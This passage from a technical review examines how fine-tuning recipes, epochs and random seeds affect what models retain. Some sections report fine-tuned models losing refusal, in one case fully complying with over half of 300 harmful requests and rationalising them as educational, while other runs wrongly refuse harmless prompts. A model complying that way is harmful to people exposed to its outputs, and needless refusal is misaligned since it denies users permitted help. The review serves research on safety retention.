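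There is good evidence that the long reasoning in the training data causes the early fall. Ren and colleagues trained another copy on the same problems and final solutions with the reasoning removed. At the checkpoints they tested, this copy never scored below 61.6% on IFEval or 88.0% on TruthfulQA helpfulness. By step 40 it answered IFEval requests in about 600 tokens. It also learned much less mathematics, reaching 82.4% on MATH-500. They didn't train on the data without reasoning at a lower learning rate, so their results don't show whether the usual advantage of low rates would return.

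Starting from a raw base model is a weaker explanation, because Marek and colleagues' small models were also raw base models and still forgot less at low learning rates. A raw model may be easier to push into a new style of answering, but Ren and colleagues didn't test this by repeating the comparison on a model that was already an assistant.

The studies also test their models differently. Rofin and colleagues used multiple-choice scoring, which doesn't penalize a model for failing to finish an answer. Ren and colleagues had the models write out answers on every test, so unfinished answers could lower their scores. Their result is therefore a real exception for anyone who wants to use the model, but it doesn't show that the lower learning rate erased more of what the base model knew.

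### Longer training, weaker data and weaker models

Higher learning rates were no longer better when training continued for longer. Ren and colleagues trained for 16 epochs at each of two learning rates, holding the rate constant after warmup.

| Step | 5 × 10⁻⁵, AIME / IFEval | 1 × 10⁻⁴, AIME / IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 53.3% / 61.8% | 55.7% / 63.3% |
| 320 | 62.7% / 65.5% | 56.7% / 63.9% |
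| 640 | 64.0% / 66.8% | 49.7% / 55.3% |
| 1,280 | 64.7% / 60.9% | 37.0% / 49.5% |

The higher rate was slightly ahead on both tests at step 160 but far behind by the end, so which rate looks better can depend on when training stops. This isn't a matched comparison of retention, because the mathematics scores also diverged. Training for 16 epochs with a learning rate that gradually fell from 5 × 10⁻⁵ did not cause similar damage, and the final IFEval score was 65.6%.

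Recovery also depended on the data. When Ren and colleagues replaced the model-written answers with shorter human solutions to the same problems, some of which skipped steps, the model finished at 74.8% on MATH-500 and 52.8% on IFEval, both below the base model's scores. Its score on coding problems fell from 37.5% to 6.5% by step 40 and recovered only to 20.4% with longer training.

Weaker models recovered less. Qwen3-1.7B ended below its base score on both MATH-500 and IFEval, and after eight epochs it still wrote about 28,000 tokens per science question. Size isn't the only factor, because Qwen3-8B ended slightly above its base score on IFEval, while Granite-4.1-8B, a model of the same size, fell from 55.2% to 42.3%. Granite's MATH-500 score rose from 74.5% to 92.9%.

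Refusal did not recover even in the 14-billion-parameter model. After eight epochs of long reasoning data, it gave fully harmful answers to 53.7% of 300 harmful requests, compared with 20.0% for the base model and 23.3% for the copy trained without the reasoning. Its reasoning often justified helping, for example on the grounds that a request was educational.

### Why epochs are hard to isolate

Comparing one epoch with two looks like a test of how often the model sees each example. It also changes the amount of training. If n is the number of examples, b the batch size and E the number of epochs, the number of steps is

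$$S = \frac{En}{b}$$

Changing E therefore changes at least one of S, n and b. With the same data and batch size, more epochs always mean more steps.

Changing the number of epochs usually changes the learning-rate schedule too, because the schedule depends on the planned length of the run. Ren and colleagues raised the rate over 64 steps in their eight-epoch run and over 128 steps in their 16-epoch run, so the rate was half as high at each early step of the longer run. The TruthfulQA score was lowest at step 20 in the shorter run and at step 40 in the longer one. The planned number of epochs had therefore altered the results before either model saw any example twice.

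Ren and colleagues separated repetition from step count by fixing the number of steps at 640.

| Examples | Batch size | Epochs | MATH-500 | AIME | IFEval | TruthfulQA, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 256 | 8 | 95.1% | 66.0% | 68.9% | 95.6% |
| 2,560 | 32 | 8 | 94.9% | 61.7% | 63.4% | 96.2% |
| 20,480 | 32 | 1 | 92.9% | 48.0% | 59.8% | 86.3% |

The last two rows have the same batch size and schedule, and each model processed 20,480 examples in total. Training on 2,560 problems eight times gave better results than training on 20,480 problems once, both on mathematics and on the other two tests. The two runs still differ in their data, and the models don't match on the task.

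In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern over a much wider range. They trained base Qwen3 and Olmo3 models on long reasoning answers, with a batch size of one and up to 51,200 steps. They chose the learning rate that worked best for one epoch, which should have favoured single-epoch training. But Olmo3-7B averaged 39% on competition mathematics and science after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, compared with 17% after one epoch on 51,200 examples.

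Much of this difference came from how often the models finished their answers. The single-pass models completed only 24% of them, and the 32-epoch models completed about 89%. Training on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer worked about as well as training on correct reasoning, which also suggests that repetition taught the model how to work through and finish an answer more than it taught mathematics. Kopiczko and colleagues did not establish why repetition helped. Too much repetition hurt Qwen3-4B, which did best at eight epochs, with 29.1%, and fell to 12.4% at 128.

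They also tested general knowledge with MMLU, scoring the probabilities of the answer options so that unfinished answers couldn't affect the result. For the same number of training steps, repeating 200 examples caused less forgetting than one pass through a larger set. So repetition doesn't always erase more of the base model's knowledge, at least with this kind of data.

For ordinary business tasks, O'Neill and colleagues trained separate models for one, two, four and eight epochs on 5,000 examples. Validation loss was lowest at about two epochs and then rose, while the judged quality of task answers held steady or improved. IFEval scores fell with more epochs in about half of the settings. In the worst case they describe, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on customer-support data, the score fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. LoRA lost about as much as full fine-tuning.

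No published study seems to have varied the number of epochs while matching models on validation loss. Such a match would need care because validation loss falls and then rises, so a model from before the lowest point can have the same loss as one from after it that has memorised far more of its training answers. The match would be even less informative in reasoning fine-tuning, because Kopiczko and colleagues saw accuracy improve while validation loss rose.

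The closest evidence comes from O'Neill and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B on the support data for eight epochs, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one. The validation losses were almost equal, at 0.13 and 0.14, but the IFEval scores were 0.15 and 0.39. The model trained at a constant rate kept much less of its instruction-following ability, so some of the damage from long training probably comes from the sustained high rate and not from repetition. This was a single pair of runs, but it agrees with the earlier evidence for low rates, and the two models are more closely matched than Ren and colleagues' pair.

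## The same recipe with different random seeds

Much of the evidence so far comes from one training run per recipe. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end differently, so a gap between two recipes is weak evidence that the recipes themselves differ if two seeds of one recipe can produce a gap as large.

### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They changed only the order of the examples and the starting values of the output layer. On held-out MNLI examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

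McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test that detects when models rely on shared words. For example, "The judge thanked the actor" doesn't imply "The actor thanked the judge", though both contain the same words. Accuracy on pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the models. Models with closely matched task accuracy therefore differed greatly in a skill that the task seems to require. This isn't forgetting, because BERT couldn't do the task at all before fine-tuning.

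D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Those models may behave differently elsewhere, and their held-out scores are no basis for choosing between them. D'Amour and colleagues found examples in image recognition, medical prediction and language processing.

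The two-weight example from the start is underspecified because any weights that add up to 3 fit the task, so the seed can determine which solution training reaches. The base weights are (0, 1). Suppose an adapter adds b times a random direction to them, and training changes only b. If the seed gives the direction (3, 1), training ends with b at 0.5 and the weights at (1.5, 1.5). If the seed gives (1, 3), b is again 0.5, but the weights are (0.5, 2.5). Both models fit every task example, but on the input (1, −1), where the base model outputs −1, they output 0 and −2.

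A real LoRA adapter depends less on its random starting values because training usually changes them. Shuttleworth and colleagues found nearly the same number of intruder dimensions with different seeds.

### Equal accuracy and different answers

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, looked at individual answers as well as overall scores. They fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tests. For overall scores, they calculated how much accuracy varied between seeds, using a measure they call variance, though its formula gives the standard deviation.

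They compared individual answers with two measures, each averaged over the ten possible pairs of seeds. Consistency is the share of test examples on which two models give the same answer. Correct consistency is the share on which both give the right answer.

| Task | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Consistency | Correct consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 94.5% | 0.16 | 96.8% | 93.0% |
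| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 85.1% | 0.24 | 94.8% | 82.4% |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 68.4% | 2.83 | 79.1% | 58.0% |
| COPA (choosing a cause or an effect) | 73.2% | 12.83 | 67.6% | 57.0% |
| RTE, SuperGLUE version (does one sentence follow from another?) | 69.6% | 18.22 | 71.8% | 56.6% |

The BoolQ models have similar accuracy, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a percentage point, yet two of them disagree on about one question in 19. That is far less than if they made their mistakes independently, in which case two models with 85% accuracy would disagree on about one question in four.

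For tasks with two possible answers, a simple formula links these measures. Let a be the average accuracy of two models and d the share of examples on which they disagree. On each of those examples exactly one model is right, so the share on which both are right is

$$c = a - \frac{d}{2}$$

For BoolQ this gives 85.05 − 2.61 = 82.44%, exactly the reported value.

Zhou and colleagues' main example of hidden disagreement contains an error. On MRPC, the task of recognising sentences with the same meaning, they report a mean accuracy of 90.3% and a correct consistency of 52.3%. These figures can't both be right, because if two models are each wrong on about 10% of the examples, both must be right on at least 80%. The BoolQ figures still support their general point.

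The very large standard deviations probably have another cause. On RTE, always giving the rarer answer scores 47.3%. Two runs stuck at that score and three runs at 84.5% would give the reported mean of 69.6% and standard deviation of 18.2. If this is what happened, the seed determined whether training worked. A comparison of retention should exclude the failed runs, because they don't match the successful ones on the task.

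Zhou and colleagues also found that answers tended to be more consistent on tasks with larger training sets. The correlation was 0.41, but with only thirteen tasks, it could be due to chance.

### Biases that change sign

The random seed can also determine whether a base model's tendencies survive fine-tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational choice. They tested each bias by comparing a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to one designed to trigger the bias. Scores range from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the model shows the bias, a negative score means it leans the other way, and zero means there is no consistent effect.

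Itzhak and colleagues trained OLMo-7B and T5-11B with high-rank LoRA on general instruction data, using three seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They give base-model scores for only a few biases. The table shows results for OLMo trained on Tulu 2.

| Measure | Base model | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Certainty effect (preferring a sure outcome to a better gamble) | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
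| Belief bias on valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.14 | −0.26 | −0.20 |
| Status-quo bias | not given | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| Negativity bias | not given | −0.03 | −0.68 | 0.10 |

General knowledge improved by about the same amount in all three models. But the certainty effect was negative with one seed, almost unchanged with another and positive with the third. A study with a single seed could have reported any of these as the effect of fine-tuning. Belief bias, which measures how far a model judges an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, moved in the same direction with all three seeds.

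T5 varied similarly when Itzhak and colleagues trained it on Flan, another instruction dataset. It scored 0.51 on MMLU with every seed, but its scores for in-group bias, the tendency to favour one's own group, were −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67.

Itzhak and colleagues describe the biases as only slightly more variable than MMLU scores. They compared the biases with scores in 17 MMLU subject areas, which vary more than the overall accuracy in the table. Overall knowledge can look so stable partly because an average over many questions hides changes that cancel out. The models match on MMLU accuracy, but the study doesn't report validation loss.

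Averaging over seeds gave a more stable pattern. The average scores correlated at 0.49 and 0.59 with those of the developers' own fully fine-tuned OLMo and T5 models. Itzhak and colleagues also trained each base model on the other's instruction data, and the resulting biases grouped more clearly by base model than by dataset. The silhouette score, which measures how well separated groups are and has a maximum of 1, was 0.104 for base model and 0.028 for dataset, so even the better grouping was loose. They found the same ordering in six Llama 2 and Mistral models that other teams had fine-tuned. Fine-tuning therefore seems to keep some of a base model's overall pattern of biases, even though a single bias can change sign in a single run.

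### Refusal after training on harmless data

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how seeds affect refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on versions of Dolly and Alpaca, two general instruction datasets, without safety-related questions. Each version had 14,624 examples. They used LoRA with the frozen weights stored at 4-bit precision, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 64. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds for five epochs and saved a checkpoint after every epoch.

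They tested each checkpoint on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, ten for each of 44 kinds of harm. The harmfulness score is the share of requests where a judge model decided that the reply gave substantial help, so a higher score means less refusal.

Fine-tuning raised this score substantially in all four combinations and with every seed, but by amounts that varied between runs. The variation was largest for Llama after four epochs on Dolly, where the five scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

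Fraser and colleagues report no validation loss, training loss or task accuracy. The models match only in their recipe and data, so we can't tell whether the one with the highest harmfulness score learned the task better or worse than the others. It's also unclear how much refusal training the base models had, because they are described as instruction-tuned but listed under the names of the versions without instruction tuning.

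Training for more epochs never restored refusal, and the average harmfulness score either kept rising after the first epoch or stayed at its new, higher level. Earlier studies had disagreed about this. Qi and colleagues (2024) reported a small fall in harmfulness between one and five epochs, while Lyu and colleagues (2024) reported a general rise. Each epoch also added about 229 training steps, so the trend can't be attributed to repetition alone.

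Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at temperature 0 the model always chooses the most probable one. The Llama models were more harmful on average at 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges over seeds overlapped so much that a study with one seed could have found the opposite. Temperature made no clear difference for Mistral.

#### How harmful the answers were

A reply can fulfil a request without being harmful, so Fraser and colleagues scored each reply that fulfilled a hate-speech request with Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates the probability that a reader would find a text toxic. They did this for one model of each type trained on Dolly, generating the replies five times at each epoch.

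In Mistral, fine-tuning raised the average toxicity, the highest scores and the spread. In Llama, the average changed much less relative to the base model, even though the model fulfilled more requests. When asked for insults to use against a relative over politics, the Llama model made a harmless remark about the economy, which had a toxicity of 0.04 but which the judge counted as fulfilling the request. Mistral answered the same prompt with a list of insults that had a toxicity of 0.90. Two models with equal harmfulness scores could therefore differ in how much harm they do.

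The same Llama model also gave opposite replies to one prompt about Asian students, reproaching the user in one and attacking the students in another. The toxicity tool gave them similar scores, 0.55 and 0.65, even though the first reply was a refusal that only described the offence.

#### Training on the model's own answers

Fraser and colleagues tested whether the loss of refusal came from the new answers or from the mechanics of fine-tuning. They had Llama-3.2-1B answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then trained it on its own answers with the same recipe and five seeds. The model ended up far less harmful than after training on the original answers. On the Dolly questions, it was safer than the base model after one epoch but slightly less safe by the end of training.

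The 4-bit storage, the adapter and the questions were the same in both cases, so the original answers must have caused most of the damage. A model has little to learn from text to which it already assigns a high probability, so its weights probably changed less. Fraser and colleagues ran this control on only one model, but the result fits the evidence from self-generated replay.

GPT-4o-mini behaved differently when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's interface. On average, it fulfilled fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning, though the scores varied widely between seeds. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds its own safety measures during or after fine-tuning, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of fine-tuning itself.

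### How much of the spread is measurement noise

Llama's range of 9 points includes randomness in the replies as well as differences between the trained models. With 440 prompts and a score near 0.78, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{440}} \approx 0.02$$

or about 2 points. Usually this describes how the score might change with a different set of prompts. All five models answered the same prompts, so luck in choosing the prompts can't explain why their scores differ. But the formula also gives the most noise that random replies could add. The noise reaches that limit only if every prompt has the same chance of a harmful reply, and prompts that a model always refuses or always answers add none.

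At this upper limit, the highest and lowest scores among five identical models would be about 4.6 points apart on average. Fraser and colleagues also picked out the most extreme of 20 groups of five scores at each temperature (two models, two datasets and five epochs), and the widest of 20 such ranges would typically be about 8 points. On this pessimistic assumption, noise alone could nearly account for the 9 points.

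*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) provides data for a better estimate. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four existing assistants with 7 to 12 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. Each assistant answered every prompt with five seeds at each of four temperatures. These were generation seeds, which affect only how a finished model picks its tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The table gives the share of prompts for which the five labels weren't all the same.

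| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 20.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.6% | 18.4% |

Replies at temperature 0 should be identical, but often they weren't. Qwen 2.5 gave the same text all five times for only 17.6% of the prompts, and Llama did so for 73.4%. Larsen thinks the likely cause is tiny rounding differences when a graphics processor handles many requests together. One changed token can then change the rest of the reply.

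The judge also added noise. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, and the judge labelled those replies inconsistently for 9 of the prompts. For Llama, it did so for 1 of 643. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge. Larsen ran this judge at its default temperature, while Fraser and colleagues ran theirs at 0, which should make its labels more consistent.

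These flips add less noise to an overall score than their frequency might suggest, because many of them cancel out. If a model complies with a prompt with probability p on each attempt, the chance that five attempts disagree is

$$1-p^5-(1-p)^5$$

This prompt adds a variance of p(1 − p), which is always between 20% and 27% of that chance. Larsen's flip rates, applied to 440 prompts, give a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 0.9 points at temperature 0 and 0.7 to 1.1 points at temperature 0.7.

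With a standard deviation of 1 point, the widest of 20 ranges would typically be about 4 points, well short of 9. So the training seed probably changed how often Fraser and colleagues' models refused, though by somewhat less than the full range. This is uncertain because Larsen's models hadn't been fine-tuned in this way, and when Fraser and colleagues tested the same model repeatedly, scores varied more for fine-tuned models than for base models.

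Noise is a bigger problem for claims about particular prompts. When a second judge labelled Llama's replies, a single reply got the same label as the majority of five replies 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. If one fine-tuned model refuses a prompt and another doesn't, showing that the models really differ on it requires repeated replies.

Stability also depends on the kind of request. Larsen classed 89% of 112 copyright requests as unstable for Llama, but none of 15 requests about self-harm. A test with many borderline requests will therefore be noisier than one where the right answer is obvious.

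### Two seeds for refusal training

The problem also arises when refusal is the task. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering ordinary political questions. For each of three versions of the training data, they compared two seeds after every epoch, up to 12. One score was missing, which left 35 comparisons on each test.

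The table shows the largest difference between the two seeds on each test. The last column shows the largest standard deviation that such a difference could have from random variation in the replies alone, calculated from the number of prompts.

| Test | Prompts | Largest difference, points | Upper limit on noise, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing political manipulation | 6,000 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| Refusing harmful prompts from matched pairs | 1,539 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
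| Wrongly refusing harmless prompts from the same pairs | 1,539 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe replies on three general tests | 2,915 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Wrongly refusing safe prompts in XSTest | 250 | 8.0 | 4.5 |

Wrongful refusal varied most, and López-Ávila and colleagues call it the least stable part of their results. XSTest, which measures it, is also the smallest test. Even if the seed had no effect, the largest of 35 differences would typically be about 2.3 standard deviations from zero. At the upper limit for noise, that is about 10 points on XSTest, so the 8-point difference could be due to chance.

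The same calculation gives about 4 points for the harmless prompts from matched pairs and 2 for political manipulation, but the observed differences were 6.5 and 4.1, which are too large for this explanation. The seed therefore did affect wrongful refusal, but the evidence comes from the larger test, not from XSTest.

The training data mattered far more than the seed. In one comparison, adding harmless prompts from matched pairs reduced wrongful refusals on held-out pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%. Two seeds are enough to support a difference that large, but too few to estimate how much a typical run varies.

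### The learning rate changes the spread

The prompt-safety experiments in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* use 15 seeds each for LoRA and full fine-tuning, the most in any direct comparison of the two methods. The main models have 400 million parameters. Full fine-tuning initially averaged 84.6% balanced accuracy on the held-out task, and LoRA averaged 82.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on safe prompts and the accuracy on unsafe ones.

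The standard deviation was 0.39 points for full fine-tuning and 1.99 for LoRA. Three unusually poor LoRA runs, which scored between 77.7% and 80.7%, caused most of that spread. They also lowered LoRA's average, but so did other runs, since ten of the 15 scored below the worst full fine-tuning run.

The learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning came from earlier work. A search then covered six rates for each method, with five seeds per rate. The table gives the average accuracy on separate validation examples, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

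| Rate relative to the original | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 86.3% (1.0) | 85.9% (0.6) |
| One quarter | 86.9% (0.8) | 86.8% (0.4) |
| One half | 86.2% (0.8) | 86.8% (0.4) |
| Original | 83.6% (1.6) | 86.6% (0.6) |
| 2.5 times | 80.5% (1.1) | 84.8% (0.7) |
| 5 times | 68.0% (11.8) | 83.2% (1.4) |

LoRA and full fine-tuning both did best at a quarter of their original learning rates. In a repeat of the main comparison at those lower rates, with 15 seeds per method, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%. LoRA's standard deviation across seeds fell from 1.99 to 0.65 points. The original rate had made LoRA less accurate and less predictable, so variation between seeds depends partly on the recipe. Researchers therefore can't safely reuse an estimate of seed noise from a study with a different learning rate.

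Seeds that varied little in task accuracy could still vary widely in other behaviour. In a related model that writes its verdict as text, the standard deviation between seeds was about 1.5 points for task accuracy and 13 to 18 points for the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that the model flagged as unsafe.

Some of the fully fine-tuned models of this kind also learned to write a reason after the verdict. They flagged 34.2% of these harmless prompts on average, compared with 45.7% for the models trained without reasons. The 11.5-point difference was too small to detect reliably, even with nine seeds for one group and 15 for the other. These models could not usefully classify prompts before training, so the variation is in how a new skill generalises, not in how much old behaviour survives.

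Even with the same seed, two training runs on this study's hardware and software may produce different models unless the software runs in a deterministic mode.

### What one run per recipe can show

One pair of runs can prove that two models with equal task scores can behave differently elsewhere, but not that their recipes caused the difference, because running the same recipe with another seed might have produced a gap just as large.

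How large a gap has to be depends on the variation between seeds. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* uses a standard formula for the smallest average difference that an experiment will usually detect:

$$\delta \approx 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and n is the number of seeds for each recipe. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The table applies the formula to standard deviations from that study, in percentage points.

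| Standard deviation between seeds | 1 seed each | 5 seeds each | 15 seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (task accuracy, LoRA at the better rate) | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 1.99 (task accuracy, LoRA at the original rate) | 7.9 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 13 (harmless prompts flagged as unsafe) | 52 | 23 | 13 |

The column for one seed is optimistic because a single run per recipe gives no estimate of σ, which has to come from another source. In simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues (2021), comparisons with one run each showed a false improvement about one time in ten and missed about three in four real improvements.

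O'Neill and colleagues found a 24-point IFEval gap when they compared learning-rate schedules. By the formula, a gap that large between single runs is convincing if the standard deviation between seeds is below about 6 points, which may well be true. For the 13-point IFEval gap between Ren and colleagues' two mathematics models to be convincing, the standard deviation would have to be about 3 points or less.

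Repeating a comparison under different conditions can partly make up for having only one seed. In Biderman and colleagues' code runs, full fine-tuning kept less base-model behaviour than LoRA at several training lengths, and Rofin and colleagues found the same ranking of learning rates in four base models. Seed variation could explain one of these results, but it is unlikely to explain why they all agree.

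## Similar task gains, different retention: choosing hyperparameters for both

Researchers usually choose hyperparameters, the numerical settings in a recipe, by trying several combinations and keeping the one with the best task score. Two groups have found that this practice accounts for much of the forgetting blamed on supervised fine-tuning. Other settings often gave nearly the same task score and preserved far more of the base model's abilities.

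### Medical calculations and product searches

In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose two tasks on which existing models do badly. In MedCalc, the model reads a short patient note and works out a value such as a clinical risk score. In ESCI, it judges whether a product is an exact match for a shopper's search, a substitute, a complement, or irrelevant.

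They trained Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on these tasks for 20 epochs, at learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁵. From each run, they kept the checkpoint with the best task score. They measured general ability as the average score on GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval, leaving out any test on which the base model scored below 50%. The table gives MedCalc accuracy followed by general ability, in percent.

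| Model | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 / 62.0 | 54.6 / 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 / 78.4 | 57.8 / 54.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.9 / 67.3 | 55.1 / 26.6 |

The Gemma models are closely matched on task accuracy, but the one trained at the lower learning rate kept 41 points more general ability. The Qwen models are less closely matched. Qwen2.5-3B scored 5 points higher on MedCalc at the higher rate, but lost almost 29 points elsewhere. The 5-point difference is probably real, because with about 1,050 test questions each MedCalc score has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

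A learning rate can also be too low. When Lin and colleagues taught mathematics to DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a programming model, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ gave the best balance between task gains and retention, while 5 × 10⁻⁷ limited the gains in mathematics. Low rates can also require longer training. At 1 × 10⁻⁶, Gemma reached its best MedCalc score only around epoch 12.

### Hard tokens and the size of each step

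To explain these results, Lin and colleagues treat a training step as moving the model's probabilities part of the way towards those in the training data. With q for the model's probabilities and p for the data's, the new probability of a token v is

$$q_{\text{new}}(v) \propto q(v)^{1-\lambda}\,p(v)^{\lambda}$$

where λ is the step size. At λ = 0 nothing changes, and at λ = 1 the model copies the data. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the model gives one of them a probability of 1% where the data give it 90%. A step with λ = 0.1 raises the model's probability to about 2%.

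They then ask how much the loss on old text can rise by the time the task loss has fallen by a fixed amount Δ. Under their assumptions, the rise is at most

$$k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps lower this limit, but only through the second term. If both constants are 1 and Δ is 0.5, cutting λ from 0.2 to 0.04 lowers the limit from 0.55 to 0.51. The theory therefore agrees with the direction of the experiments but doesn't predict an effect as large as Gemma's. It also rests on a simplified version of fine-tuning, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

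A second result is that the largest safe step shrinks as examples contain more hard tokens, the ones to which the model gives a low probability. For a fixed limit on forgetting, this step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the average number of hard tokens in an example, so answers with 25 hard tokens would need steps a fifth as large as answers with one. This fits the ESCI results, where the lowest learning rate gave the best balance when the training answers included reasoning, but 5 × 10⁻⁶ did about as well as 1 × 10⁻⁶ when they contained only the label.

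Hard tokens also contribute most to k₁ and k₂, so Lin and colleagues tried giving them less influence. Their method, token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), multiplies each token's loss by

$$w = p^{1/\tau}$$

where p is now the probability the model gives to the correct token. They set τ for each batch to the median of the answers' average losses, and never let a weight fall below 0.01. With τ at 0.5, a token with probability 0.9 has a weight of 0.81, and one with probability 0.1 has a weight of 0.01. As the model learns a hard token, its weight rises.

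At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, TALR raised average general ability across the three models from 38.1% to 50.2%, while MedCalc accuracy fell from 55.8% to 54.2%. Ordinary SFT at 1 × 10⁻⁶ scored 69.2% on general ability and 53.4% on MedCalc, so lowering the learning rate preserved 19 points more general ability than using TALR at the higher rate, with almost the same task accuracy. Adding TALR at the lower rate raised general ability by 2.5 points but reduced MedCalc accuracy by 3.3 points.

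LoRA and a KL penalty also did little in these experiments, but neither was tested well. LoRA averaged only 18.1% and 26.6% on MedCalc at the two learning rates, which were probably too low for it. It learned far too little for a comparison of retention. The KL penalty hardly changed the results, but Lin and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.001. Marek and colleagues had almost eliminated forgetting with a KL penalty.

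### Twenty-one settings for each task

Joshi and colleagues searched through many more combinations of settings. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They repeated the comparison on the 14-billion-parameter version and tried a range of learning rates on Llama-3.1-8B. They used three new tasks:

- Science, a set of multiple-choice chemistry questions.
- ToolUse, which involves choosing which software tools to call and what to pass to them.
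- MBE, questions from the Multistate Bar Examination, a multiple-choice test for American lawyers.

The retention score was the average across nine abilities: coding, instruction following, truthfulness, general knowledge, everyday reasoning, working out what pronouns refer to, mathematics, refusing harmful requests (WildGuardTest) and resisting jailbreaks (WildJailbreak). The sweep for the 7-billion-parameter model combined seven learning rates, from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴, with batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64, giving 21 settings for each task. Each setting ran for two epochs with three seeds.

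Their clearest pair comes from ToolUse, with retention measured on six general tests that didn't include refusal. One set of runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64, and the other used 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 16. The second scored 1.03 points lower on the task (66.32% against 67.35%), which is one of ToolUse's 97 test questions, but kept 9.27 points more on the general tests.

Most of the difference in retention came from a few tests. The base model scored 73.3% on IFEval, the lower-rate model 69.9% and the higher-rate model 40.1%. On MMLU, the two fine-tuned models were only about a point apart. Retention varied between seeds by well under a point, so random variation in training can't explain the gap. The match between the two models' task scores is less certain, because a score from 97 questions has a standard error of nearly 5 points.

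The runs in this pair differ in both learning rate and batch size, but the larger search helps separate their effects. Learning rate had the stronger effect on forgetting, as expected if large steps cause more drift for each unit of loss they remove. At learning rates too low to cause severe forgetting, models trained with batches of 16 generally learned the task about as well as those trained with larger batches, or better, without forgetting more. This is probably because smaller batches mean more steps.

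A third epoch also adds steps, but it helped less. On Science, it brought modest task gains at low learning rates with little change in retention, but these runs still scored below the best two-epoch runs at higher rates. Shorter training would not have prevented severe forgetting in the high-rate runs, because the forgetting began early.

### Two rules for choosing a setting

Joshi and colleagues propose two ways of taking retention into account. For a setting h, let G(h) be the gain in task accuracy over the base model, and F(h) the fall in average accuracy on the nine older abilities. The first rule picks the setting with the largest difference between them:

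$$h^* = \arg\max_h\,[\,G(h) - F(h)\,]$$

The second sets a limit ε on forgetting and picks the largest gain within it:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h\,G(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(h) \le \epsilon$$

For SFT on Science, the first rule and the usual practice of maximising the task score led to different settings.

| Chosen by | Task gain, points | Forgetting, points | Gain minus forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
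| Task score alone | 36.8 | 8.5 | 28.3 |
| Gain minus forgetting | 34.6 | 1.4 | 33.2 |

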